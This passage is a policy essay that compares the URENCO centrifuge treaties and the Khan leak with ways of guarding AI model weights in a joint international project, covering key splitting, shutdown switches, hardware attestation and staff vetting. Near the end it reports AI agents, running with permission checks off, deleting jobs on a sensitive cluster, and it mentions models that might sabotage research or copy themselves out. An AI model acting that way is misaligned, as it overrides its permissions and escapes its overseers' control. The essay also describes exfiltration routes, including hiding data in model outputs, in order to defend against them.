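General Electric could keep its engine core secret by building it in its own factories, but the partners in the uranium centrifuge companies had to rely on one another to guard their technology. The British, West German and Dutch governments had each developed centrifuges for enriching uranium, and in 1970 they agreed to pool that know-how in joint companies. Within six years, an engineer at a Dutch contractor had taken centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to make material for nuclear weapons.

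### How a fuel plant can make bomb material

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that easily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, and weapons usually need about 90%.

A gas centrifuge is a thin tube that spins in a vacuum faster than the speed of sound. Operators feed it uranium hexafluoride gas, and the spin pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall, so the gas near the centre becomes richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant connects thousands of them in a cascade, where each stage passes its richer gas on to the next.

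The same centrifuges can make fuel or bomb material, and most of the work of making bomb material is done by the time the uranium is enriched enough for fuel. A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7 kg of uranium-235. If no uranium-235 were lost, a plant would have to remove about 820 kg of uranium-238 to bring the rest up to 4% for fuel, and only 170 kg more to reach 90% for a bomb.

Real plants do lose some uranium-235. Engineers measure the work of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% takes about 193 SWU if the plant starts from natural uranium and its waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. It takes only about 50 SWU if the plant starts from 27 kg of reactor fuel enriched to 4%. The plant has therefore done roughly three quarters of the work by the time its uranium is enriched enough for a power station.

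A large reactor uses about 25 tonnes of fuel a year, which takes around 130,000 separative work units (SWU) to enrich. The same amount of enrichment work could produce about 680 kg of 90% enriched uranium, enough for more than twenty bombs. In the Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*, Matthew Bunn, a nuclear expert at Harvard, says that getting this material is the hard part of making a bomb. Centrifuge plants are also fairly easy to hide, because they use much less electricity than plants using the older method, gaseous diffusion.

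### What the three governments agreed

The treaty is named after Almelo, the Dutch town where the governments signed it and where URENCO still has a plant. Its text is in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Article I gives each government, or the companies it nominates, the right to an equal interest in the joint enterprises.

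An annex on patents deals with the possibility that the partners' existing technology may not have been of equal value. Each government had to give the joint company a free licence to its existing know-how. Three experts, one from each country, would then judge how much each country's know-how had contributed to the first joint plant design, and the company would pay royalties in those proportions for a fixed period. Unlike at ITER, the joint company owns whatever the partners develop together.

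Article III stops the partners from competing with their own venture. No government may support commercial enrichment by centrifuge outside the venture. A government that wants to start new commercial research on centrifuges must first offer the project to the joint company, which has four months to accept. In return, the company must do its best to fill every order from customers in the three countries, and it must fill an order if the customer's country covers any missing finance. Without this promise, a partner that gave up its national programme might be the last to receive fuel.

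Article II puts a Joint Committee of the three governments above the company. Each government has one vote, and every decision has to be unanimous. The committee decides how to classify information and whether know-how, licences or equipment may leave the three countries. It also approves the sites of major plants and any change in the company's make-up, and it can issue directives that the company must carry out. Managers run the business from day to day, but any one government can stop an export. (The treaty also provides for arbitration between the governments, unless one of them objects on security grounds.)

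Article V and a second annex set the security rules. The annex matches the countries' secrecy grades, so a British "secret" document is "geheim" in Germany and the Netherlands, and the country that receives it cannot lower the grade without the sender's consent. Visitors to restricted areas need clearance at the right level and a written accreditation, sent ahead, that specifies what they may see and for how long. If someone loses or leaks classified material, or reasonably suspects a leak, the country that supplied it must be told "without delay". For jointly developed material, the Joint Committee must be told. The country where the leak happened has sole control over the investigation and any prosecution.

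Article VI obliges the governments to ensure that nothing from the collaboration helps a state without nuclear weapons to get them. This applies to every state that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, including West Germany and the Netherlands. The joint companies may not produce weapons-grade uranium for weapons, and Article VII provides for international safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting for nuclear material.

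### How Khan got the designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner in URENCO. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), Khan visited the plant at Almelo within a week of joining, without official clearance, and returned many times with his employers' consent.

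Khan's security clearance is unclear. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, gives it as "restricted" in one place and "secret" in another. Either way, all three governments had to approve a citizen of any other country before he could work on the project, but nobody told the Joint Committee about Khan. The Dutch later forced a security officer to retire over this.

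India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his services. Late that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate documents about two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, into Dutch. He had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. According to the British file, he also spent several days in an area of the site known as the "brain box", and someone saw him carrying a writing pad around the production facilities.

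FDO also let Khan take documents home. According to *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005), by the Dutch broadcaster VPRO, he had offered to have his wife translate technical reports into English, and FDO agreed. VPRO also describes a secret report from July 1979, in which Dutch officials concluded that he could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges. The report's annexes list work he did on the 4M, the newest model at the time, although the government had maintained that he took only outdated technology.

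Several people noticed that something was wrong, including Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO whom Khan asked in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at his home. The table combines Laufer's chronology with the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo on how the state had treated him.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Khan asks for technical information unrelated to his own projects | Dutch intelligence starts to monitor him |
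| 1975 | Veerman phones FDO's parent company twice, anonymously, about a foreign colleague | He sees no sign of action |
| October 1975 | Khan reportedly asks "suspicious questions" at a Swiss trade show | FDO moves him off centrifuge work |
| September 1976 | Veerman gives the parent company's directors details, with a security service officer present | Khan has already been gone for nine months |
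| Mid-1977 | Veerman shows FDO a letter in which Khan asks for photographs of secret material | In October FDO applies for permission to dismiss Veerman |

Veerman told the security service in 1979 that someone at FDO had suggested burning the letter, because it would be dangerous for the firm if the police got hold of it. FDO said it dismissed him for lack of work. In 1986 the national ombudsman found no direct link between the dismissal and what Veerman told the security service, but the Dutch whistleblowers' authority later found it plausible that his warnings were the reason.

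An early warning could have stopped Khan, so the dates of the warnings matter. Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had alerted his managers while Khan was still at FDO, but the official Dutch inquiry dated his first warning to September 1976. The ministry accepts that Veerman made the anonymous calls in 1975, but it could not establish whether he named Khan in them.

Khan left for Pakistan on 15 December 1975 with copies of centrifuge blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied parts and materials.

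Britain apparently learned of this only years later. Hansard's *HC Deb 17 January 1980 vol 976 cc792-3W* (1980) records the MP Tam Dalyell asking why the Dutch had taken four years to report the breach. Margaret Thatcher replied that the Dutch inquiry had examined how far officials understood the significance of what Khan was doing. Perhaps they didn't, but the treaty required a report as soon as there was reasonable suspicion. It also left the investigation to the Dutch, who had the most reason to be embarrassed by the breach.

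According to the British file, officials mistakenly assumed that anyone with the right security clearance could safely see centrifuge designs. But vetting for classified work served a different purpose from preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and in the 1970s Pakistan may not have looked like a risk. The summary also criticises the Dutch for not reviewing staff continuously, since a clearance that looked reasonable in 1972 needed review after India's 1974 nuclear test, which may have changed Khan's intentions.

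### Where the designs went

The list of suppliers was probably about as useful to Pakistan as the drawings. Pakistan began buying parts from URENCO's suppliers in August 1975, while Khan was still at FDO. One order was for 6,200 special steel tubes according to the British file, or 6,500 according to the Dutch report cited in the US Embassy in The Hague's *The Khan Affair* (1980).

In July 1976 Bhutto gave Khan control of Pakistan's enrichment programme. His laboratory first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, and by the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. Laufer traces Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, to the German G-1, but Western officials cited by Arms Control Wonk (2006) thought it came from another URENCO design, called CNOR. Its replacement, the P-2, was a version of the G-2 and could spin twice as fast as the P-1.

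When Pakistan moved to the P-2, Khan had spare P-1 parts to sell. His network reportedly sent Iran more than 2,000 components by 1995. In 1997 it sold Libya 20 complete P-1 machines and parts for 200 more. Khan reportedly earned over $100 million from Libya alone. He is also suspected of supplying North Korea, though the evidence is weaker. In October 2003 a cargo ship bound for Libya was found carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, and in February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television.

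The Dutch never managed to punish Khan. Laufer reports that American intelligence officials, who wanted to keep watching him, twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison, but two years later an appeals court overturned the conviction because he had not received a proper summons.

### What changed afterwards

In February 1980 the Dutch government sent its parliament a report on the affair, expressing deep regret and promising to do its utmost to prevent a repetition, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 11 March 1980 vol 980 cc484-5W* (1980). But in the late 1980s German engineers who had worked on centrifuges for a URENCO contractor sold designs to Iraq. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, report that the three countries have shared a data protection system since at least the mid-1990s,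 with support from their counterintelligence services and police.

Stopping the trade in parts was harder still, because many of them look like ordinary industrial goods. Arms Control Wonk describes a Dutch supplier who exported parts to Pakistan in 2001 and was acquitted because the government had not promptly told him that the sale was illegal.

The largest change came when URENCO's French rival, Areva, wanted to replace its ageing diffusion plant with centrifuges. URENCO moved its centrifuge know-how into a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and Areva became half owner of it. France could not simply buy centrifuges and study them. The four governments set the terms in the Treaty of Cardiff, signed in July 2005 and in force a year later. The text is in the UK government's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007).

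ETC develops and makes the centrifuges and supplies them to both its owners, which compete with each other to sell enrichment. Hibbs and Rengifo describe the plants as black boxes to the companies that run them.

Under Article VII of the treaty, nobody may see classified information merely because they own shares in ETC, directly or indirectly. The German utility RWE, for example, owns a sixth of URENCO, which owns half of ETC, but this stake gives it no right to see a rotor drawing. The European Commission, as competition authority, also required the two owners to keep their commercial data from ETC's managers, because otherwise the owners could have used their shared supplier to fix prices.

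The Treaty of Cardiff also protects URENCO and Areva (now Orano) from losing their centrifuge supplier, ETC, as Russian airlines whose engines had French cores lost theirs in 2022. Nothing in the treaty may hinder the two companies' right to obtain as many centrifuges as they certify they need, and the governments must ensure that ETC does not discriminate between customers in the four countries.

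A Quadripartite Committee of the four governments supervises ETC, and shareholders have no seat on it. Its decisions, like the Joint Committee's, must be unanimous. They cover transfers of technology out of the four countries, changes in the control of ETC and the location of its factories.

The rules on leaks are somewhat stricter than in 1970. A country that loses classified information, or suspects a leak, must promptly tell the committee and the security agencies of the other three. The country still investigates itself, but it must then tell its partners the results and what it has done to prevent another leak. French plants that use ETC's machines must also stay under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

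The black box arrangement has a few exceptions. A nuclear regulator cannot certify that a plant is safe without knowing something about the machines inside it, and the people who build the centrifuges have to see some of the parts. In these "gray" areas, as Hibbs and Rengifo call them, ETC shares a limited amount of classified information, divided up so that nobody gets much of it. For the plant URENCO opened in New Mexico in 2010, a small number of people at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and URENCO's American subsidiary received some design details under formal agreements.

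### Who owns URENCO

If shareholders cannot see the technology, it should matter less who they are. The owners of URENCO tested this idea in 2013, when all of them were prepared to sell. The British government wanted to reduce its debt, and the German utilities RWE and E.ON had little use for an enrichment company once Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations. The Dutch government at first wanted to keep its third, but in May 2013 it agreed to sell on conditions. Hibbs and Rengifo cite an estimate that the whole company might be worth around $15 billion.

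The Dutch wanted the three governments to have rights that would override those of any new shareholder. The governments would approve each buyer and the size of its stake, and could take away its voting rights. They could veto later share sales and changes in the company's structure, and dismiss directors who created a security risk. They would also have a say over new enrichment contracts. Interested buyers replied that no new owner would find this acceptable.

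Hibbs and Rengifo thought that a sale of URENCO would probably be safe, because the governments, rather than the shareholders, are responsible for the secrets. Their argument is convincing about access, but a shareholder also appoints directors and can press for new customers and plants without ever seeing a drawing. The Dutch, who had already had centrifuge designs stolen once, wanted to control that influence too, and buyers would not pay billions for shares that carried so little influence. The sale did not happen. Nuclear Engineering International covered a later report that a Japanese state bank and the American company Centrus would bid for at least half of URENCO, but that did not lead to a sale either.

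In December 2026 the British and Dutch states still own a third of URENCO each, and RWE and E.ON share the remaining third. Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026) cites a German newspaper's report that the government in Berlin would pay €4 billion for the utilities' shares, which would value URENCO at €12 billion. BÖRSE ONLINE reports that Germany's draft budget for 2027 includes €4 billion for energy shareholdings. The German government has not confirmed the plan.

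URENCO's growing involvement in military work is reportedly part of the reason. In June 2026 Britain formally asked the company to help it make fuel for military reactors again. *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Berendsen, 2026), a letter to the Dutch parliament, states that Britain reserved the right to use URENCO's technology for national defence when the partners founded the company, and that URENCO was obliged to cooperate.

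The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) explains why the treaties allow this. The Treaty of Almelo forbids the joint companies to make weapons-grade uranium for weapons, but British submarines use it as reactor fuel. Britain could also build a separate military plant, since the ban on centrifuge work outside the venture covers only commercial work. Neither committee has explicit power to refuse centrifuges to a partner state.

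However, the Netherlands, Germany or France could try to block the supply through ETC's corporate structure, because URENCO and Orano each own half of the company. The Panel thinks this is unlikely, especially for France, which itself makes submarine fuel with ETC's centrifuges. But shares in ETC may carry a veto over military use that the treaties don't provide, even though they give no access to the technology. That may help explain why a government would want to buy back into URENCO now.

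### What the protection depended on

Centrifuge secrets are easier to guard when few people know the whole machine. Neither a steel tube supplier nor a plant operator needs to know how the bearing works. FDO's work covered only part of the technology, and Khan saw so much of the rest because he had to read every page he translated. Since 2006 most of the design knowledge has been in one company, so the four governments have fewer offices and contractors to watch than in the 1970s. But the people who understand the whole machine are more valuable to a thief, and they eventually retire or change jobs.

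A thief who has the drawings still has to build the centrifuges, which is difficult because the rotor must survive enormous forces and a small imbalance can destroy it. Khan had blueprints, a list of suppliers and a government's backing, yet Pakistan took more than two years after his return to enrich any uranium and most of a decade to make enough for a bomb. In 2000, Libya ordered parts for 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, about a million parts at around 100 per machine, and it had no working plant when it gave up three years later. These delays, which a thief of model weights would not face, gave governments time to trace orders and stop shipments.

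Inspections guard against a partner misusing its own plant. IAEA and Euratom inspectors can check how much uranium enters and leaves, and how enriched it is, without learning how the centrifuges work. In the early 1980s the URENCO countries and several others agreed on a compromise that also lets inspectors into the cascade halls at short notice, for instance to check whether pipes have been rearranged to make weapons-grade uranium. These inspections would not have caught Khan, because copying a drawing does not change the amount of uranium in a plant. His enrichment plant at Kahuta was outside the inspection system, since Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

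## Who would hold the model weights and the data centres

Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished model, whereas a thief with centrifuge drawings still has to build the centrifuges. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours. The owner might not notice, because the original would still be there.

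Chips are much harder to steal or hide than model weights. According to Belfield, a leading training run may need about as much power by 2030 as a city of a million people, so governments can track large data centres fairly well. But that helps less once the weights have been stolen, because four servers with eight H100 chips each could hold the whole model and answer questions. A thief would need a data centre only to serve millions of users or to train a better model.

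### What there is to steal

Weights are only one of the secrets that a joint developer would have to guard.

| Secret | Form | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A file of perhaps a few terabytes | Encryption, limits on outgoing data | Chips need the readable numbers to run the model |
| Training methods | Code, settings and notes | Limits on who can see them | Small enough to send in an email |
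| What staff know | Memory | Vetting, contracts, dividing up the work | People change jobs |

A rival state might value the methods more than the weights. A stolen model falls behind within months, but a laboratory that learns how its competitor prepares data and runs reinforcement learning can use that knowledge for its next model too. Methods are also easier to smuggle out. A site can restrict outgoing data so tightly that 2 terabytes of weights would take weeks to copy out, but the same limit would hardly slow down a few pages of notes. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. A breach like that can expose researchers' discussions of their methods, even if the weights are safe on another system.

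### Splitting the key among nine founders

MacAskill's main worry in his plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" is that a member might take the weights. The project would encrypt them and give each of the nine founding members a part, so that nobody could read them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. According to Forethought, this is meant to stop the United States from taking the model for itself once the project has built AGI.

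The founders could encrypt the weights, store the encrypted file anywhere, and split only the key, which is a number of up to 78 digits. Without the key, the file is unreadable. MacAskill suggests splitting the key with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The three people each get one point on the line, (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses *x* = 0 at 7. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross *x* = 0 at any number.

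For six of nine, the line becomes a curve with five random coefficients:

*y* = key + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Each founder gets one point on the curve. Six points determine it, while five leave every possible key equally likely. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, because ordinary numbers would give hints about the size of the key.)

If any six of the nine founders can unlock the weights, any four can block access, since only five would be left. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could block together, and so could the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 leave out the United States.

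| Founders needed to unlock | Founders who can block | Possible unlocking groups | Groups without the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 126 | 56 |
| 6 (MacAskill's proposal) | 4 | 84 | 28 |
| 7 | 3 | 36 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A high threshold also makes accidents more dangerous. With a threshold of six shares out of nine, the project would lose the model for good if four founders lost theirs, for instance in a botched computer upgrade.

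This fits badly with the rest of the plan. The United States would provide 52% of the money and hold 52% of the votes, but it could neither unlock the weights alone nor stop the others from doing so. The other eight founders would hold 15% of the equity between them, and six of them could open the file against American wishes. Washington would probably refuse these terms. One fix is to encrypt the file twice, with one key held only by the United States and another shared among the other eight. Opening it would then require the consent of the United States and of, say, five others, which is closer to the voting rules for major decisions.

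The more serious limit is that a chip cannot calculate with encrypted weights at a useful speed, so the weights must be readable in memory whenever the model runs. During training, the software also rewrites them constantly for months. Cryptographers have found ways to run a model on split weights without recombining them, but in 2023 one of these methods took about five minutes to produce one word fragment with a model of only 7 billion weights.

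Splitting the key therefore protects a model in storage, such as a backup, a retired version or a new model that the founders haven't agreed to use. Once they agree to use a model, whoever controls the machines that run it can try to copy it. MacAskill seems aware of this problem, since the proposal includes the words "if technically feasible".

Encryption may also weaken over time. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that, according to US officials, the two companies have developed software that can break certain encryption standards. Shamir's method would remain secure, because no amount of computing can extract a key from five points. But the cipher on the file and the links that carry the shares have no such guarantee, so a thief could copy the encrypted weights today and decrypt them if the cipher is later broken.

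### Data centres and shut-off switches

MacAskill would put half of the project's data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries. Building in the United States would make the plan more attractive to the US government, and electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand there. To guard against an American takeover, the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

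A host state has many ways to take over a site, and some need no troops. In September 2025 the Dutch government used an old law to give itself the power to overrule the management of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared that the company's know-how would leave Europe. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which left European carmakers short of chips, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. The case gives some support for spreading a joint project's sites among the member countries, since each host would have something the others need.

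The United States would still have the advantage. MacAskill's plan is to hire an existing company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so an American government that seized its half of the chips would probably also get most of the staff. If it had copied the weights too, the switches would hardly matter, because the country has plenty of other chips to run the model on. The switches only restrain a host that has the project's data centres but not its weights.

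A switch also has to work when the host doesn't want it to. If it depends on a signal from abroad, the host can cut the cable. Engineers can avoid this by designing the chips to stop unless they receive a new permit every week. But then a broken cable also stops the model and disrupts the hospitals and ministries that use it.

A government with a shutdown switch might threaten to use it over a fishing dispute, much as Nixon used an engine licence to get a French promise on tariffs. A hacker might also steal the codes. Suppose each of nine switches independently has a 2% chance per year of being triggered for a bad reason. If any one switch can shut the project down, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 17% per year. If two are required, it falls to about 1.3%.

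Weekly permits signed by six founders would be safer still, because it would take four governments to stop the chips. But a larger group takes longer to agree in an emergency, for example if the model starts to behave dangerously. It would make sense to let any one founder pause the chips for a day or two and require four to keep them off for longer.

MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept switches over its own sites, and describes a milder version that Lukas Finnveden suggested. Each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy that share, wherever the chips were, if it thought the others were breaking the agreement. A founder that misused this power would destroy only its own chips. But the threat would be weak, since a country with 2% of the chips could slow a takeover by only about 2%.

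### What the chips themselves can enforce

Hardware could close the gap that split keys leave by decrypting the weights only inside a chip that nobody can look into. This would require three techniques to work together.

In remote attestation, a chip proves what it is and what software it has loaded. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a report. Each founder's own computers would check the signature and compare the software with a list that the founders had approved. Under multi-party approval, no single person or government could change that list. Each founder satisfied with the result would then send its share of the key that decrypts the weights, encrypted so that only that chip could open it. After receiving six shares, the chip would rebuild the key internally and decrypt the weights in protected memory. Confidential computing encrypts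 everything leaving this protected area, so the owner of the building could not read it.

Most of the security technology exists, but it is not as strong as the founders would need. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account. It is a draft from a non-profit task force that drew on security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. On Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia's AI chips, memory isolation and code checking still depend on the ordinary processor next to the AI chip. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. That is reasonable for a bank that rents chips from a cloud company, but a host state that had turned against its partners would have physical access to the chips.

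Physical attacks are not very expensive either. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University attached a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the keys that Intel processors use to prove their identity. This also let them undermine Nvidia's protection, which relied on the processor.

Another gap is that an attacker may combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to get data out. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the ordinary processor from the set of parts that have to be trusted and checks the order of the operations. They warn that such features take years to develop, so a buyer has to influence chipmakers while the chips are still being designed. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, also treats hardware that protects weights in highly sensitive national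 security settings as still to be developed.

Even if the chips were perfect, the non-American founders would have to trust Nvidia, an American company that issues the certificates attestation relies on. If the US government forced Nvidia to certify a fake chip, the founders' computers would accept the signature as valid and release their shares. Having a second manufacturer or a neutral body test random chips would help, but the partners have no alternative supplier of comparable quality. In 2026 the hardware can protect weights against a hacker who has broken into the host's software, but not yet against the host government.

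### What it takes to keep a state-level thief out

Security specialists mostly use a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the American research institute RAND introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The descriptions in the table follow a summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
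| 2 | Most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the most capable institutions, such as large intelligence services |
| 5 | Most of those institutions' top-priority operations |

A frontier model would be a top-priority target for several intelligence services, so a joint developer would need level 5, or at least level 4. Leading developers are well short of that. Mehta, summarising a Financial Times report from December 2026, writes that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, said neither had fully reached level 3.

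Anthropic's protections for its model weights target cybercriminals, activists and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's document. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who exploit undiscovered software flaws, and Anthropic believes no other developer's protections do either. The company lists ten protections, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights.

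Outsiders have gained access to AI companies' systems and models. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported in September that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of a rival's model. In April, contractors at data-labelling firms that worked for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. They did not get any weights, but the incident resembles the Khan case, since he also worked for a contractor.

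The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. That is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a spy would keep quiet and the victim would still have the file. War on the Rocks (2025) cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which concluded that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important secrets of American laboratories, including weights. The same report described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000, so sabotage is also a concern.

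For level 5, Thiergart and colleagues imagine an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of what is publicly known. Their defence is a network with no connection to the outside world, where systems can read the weights only inside "weight enclaves". An enclave runs only software that staff have tested and signed, and a physical limit on its outgoing connection slows any copying. If the limit were one megabyte per second, 2 terabytes would take 23 days to leave. The rooms have no ordinary windows, shielding stops radio signals from leaking out, and everyone enters through at least two interlocking doors.

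The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. It says the work has to start now because buildings and hardware take years. A joint project that hasn't chosen a site yet has an advantage, because it can build the rooms to this level from the start instead of converting old ones.

But the design conflicts with a joint project in two ways. The first is that it limits who can use the model. A network without outside connections suits a laboratory that uses its model for research, which is the case the draft mainly addresses, but it can't offer an API to the partner states' hospitals and companies. Members could build their own secure rooms and connect them by encrypted lines, which might be enough for an army or a ministry. For other users, the project would need a weaker model on a less protected network.

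That second network would have to send out a lot of text. If it sent ten thousand answers per second at two kilobytes each, its output would be 20 megabytes per second, and a thief who could hide data in all of it would need only 28 hours to extract 2 terabytes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking whether the model would have produced those answers, which leaves less room for hidden data. This is meant to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or even years.

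The other conflict is over location, because spreading the sites out protects the founders against the host state but makes theft easier. Each weight enclave has to be in one building, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make it impossible to train one model across several sites, though they speculate that reinforcement learning might work if couriers carried the updates between sites once a day. Otherwise, the project would have to train the model in one place, and the host state would have both the chips and the readable weights throughout training.

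### Whether more members mean more ways in

MacAskill lists as a drawback of an international project that information security would be harder than in an American one. Belfield agrees that the US government would have legitimate reasons to worry, and mentions Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who passed secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. But several other atomic spies were Americans, and the United States has shared sensitive intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand for decades.

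The risk that each additional member adds depends on what it holds. If nine founders each ran a complete copy of the model and each copy had a 2% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 17%. If each held only a share of the key to a stored model, a thief would need six shares, and the chance of six leaking would be less than one in a hundred million. That second figure is too optimistic because it assumes that the leaks are independent, and a single flaw in shared software might expose all nine. Giving members key shares and access to the model still looks safer than giving them copies.

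Belfield also considers giving the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, much as a central enrichment plant supplies fuel to power stations. The licensees could adapt and run the model, and inspectors would check that nobody copied it or trained it to do something dangerous. The analogy is weak here because uranium inspectors look for missing material, and copying a file leaves nothing missing. The black-box plants of URENCO and Orano are a better model, but in 2026 no chip can hide weights from its operator as well as a sealed centrifuge hides its rotor.

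A joint project might still be more secure than the companies are today. Governments could give it classified warnings about attackers and provide specialists who know how intelligence services work, which is the kind of help Rosen wants for the private laboratories. It would also have fewer copies of the weights to guard if member states actually stopped frontier training elsewhere. But it would probably be riskier than a single-state project with the same protections, because each additional member would bring its own officials and suppliers.

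### Clearances, compartments and people who leave

Belfield would locate the project's clusters in the United States and have the American security services protect them and vet staff. This is simple, but the US government could then exclude any partner's researchers without giving a reason. If the partners matched their secrecy grades, as in URENCO, each government could rely on the others' clearances, but security would then depend on the least careful government. A joint vetting office, in which any member could object to a candidate, would take longer but avoid both problems.

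Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five tiers. Those in the lowest get basic background checks and sign a secrecy agreement, while those in the highest are interviewed, closely monitored and restricted in what they may do after leaving. Only top-tier staff may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and even they may not go in alone. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough without government help. A joint project would at least have governments that could help with vetting.

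The rules would keep out some of the people the project needs most. Many government sites require citizenship and reject anyone with close friends or family in a hostile country. In 2022 the think tank MacroPolo counted where leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degrees, and found slightly more from China (38%) than from the United States (37%). A strict rule on origins would exclude many of these researchers. American law usually forbids a company to turn away non-citizens unless the government requires it.

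Belfield also describes what the work would be like. Vetting covers finances, drug use and sexual preferences, and staff may need permission to travel to a conference. They work in small, stuffy, windowless rooms without their phones and often without tools such as Slack. Belfield expects these conditions to severely harm recruitment, retention and the pace of research. MacAskill is more hopeful. He thinks top researchers may accept arduous rules more readily if several countries share control, since some would be reluctant to work for a single government.

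Compartments and enclaves would slow engineers down most when a training run goes wrong. Nobody can write code interactively in a weight enclave, so staff have to test and sign every fix before using it. The leading cluster that Abecassis and colleagues projected for 2026 would cost about $4 million a day if its cost were spread over four years. If each of ten problems stopped it for an extra day, the project would lose $40 million, which is tolerable. The lost time may matter more, especially if competitors are not working under the same rules.

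Secrecy can also lead to bad decisions. Belfield gives the example of the Cold War "missile gap", when American officials overestimated the number of Soviet missiles and too few people could see the evidence to correct them. Belfield recommends strong protection for whistleblowers and oversight by parliaments and courts. Whistleblower protection would have helped URENCO's partners, since the Dutch photographer who warned about Khan lost his job.

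The rules need to cover AI agents as well as people, because models now write much of the code. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as another kind of insider, although their first draft has no specific rules for it. According to the commentary on Anthropic's risk report, agents running at the company with permission checks switched off deleted many computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. The company couldn't confirm whether this was an honest mistake, because it had no monitoring record of those agents.

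Rules for people who leave are the hardest to enforce. A contract can impose a lifetime duty of secrecy, but nobody can check what a former employee tells a new colleague. Paid leave works better, because much of what a former employee knows is out of date after a year. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year while still paying them. Such waiting periods depend on the host state's labour law, and California, where many of the leading laboratories are based, doesn't enforce agreements not to join a competitor. A joint project could write the waiting period into its treaty so that it applied in every member state. It still couldn't enforce the rule against someone who moved to a country outside the treaty, just as Khan couldn't be reached once he had returned to Pakistan.

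## Voting, leadership and deadlock

Shared keys and shutdown switches are a last resort. Partners settle most disagreements by voting, or by bargaining with the voting rule in mind. They have to offer something to a government that can block a decision, but they can ignore one whose vote they don't need.
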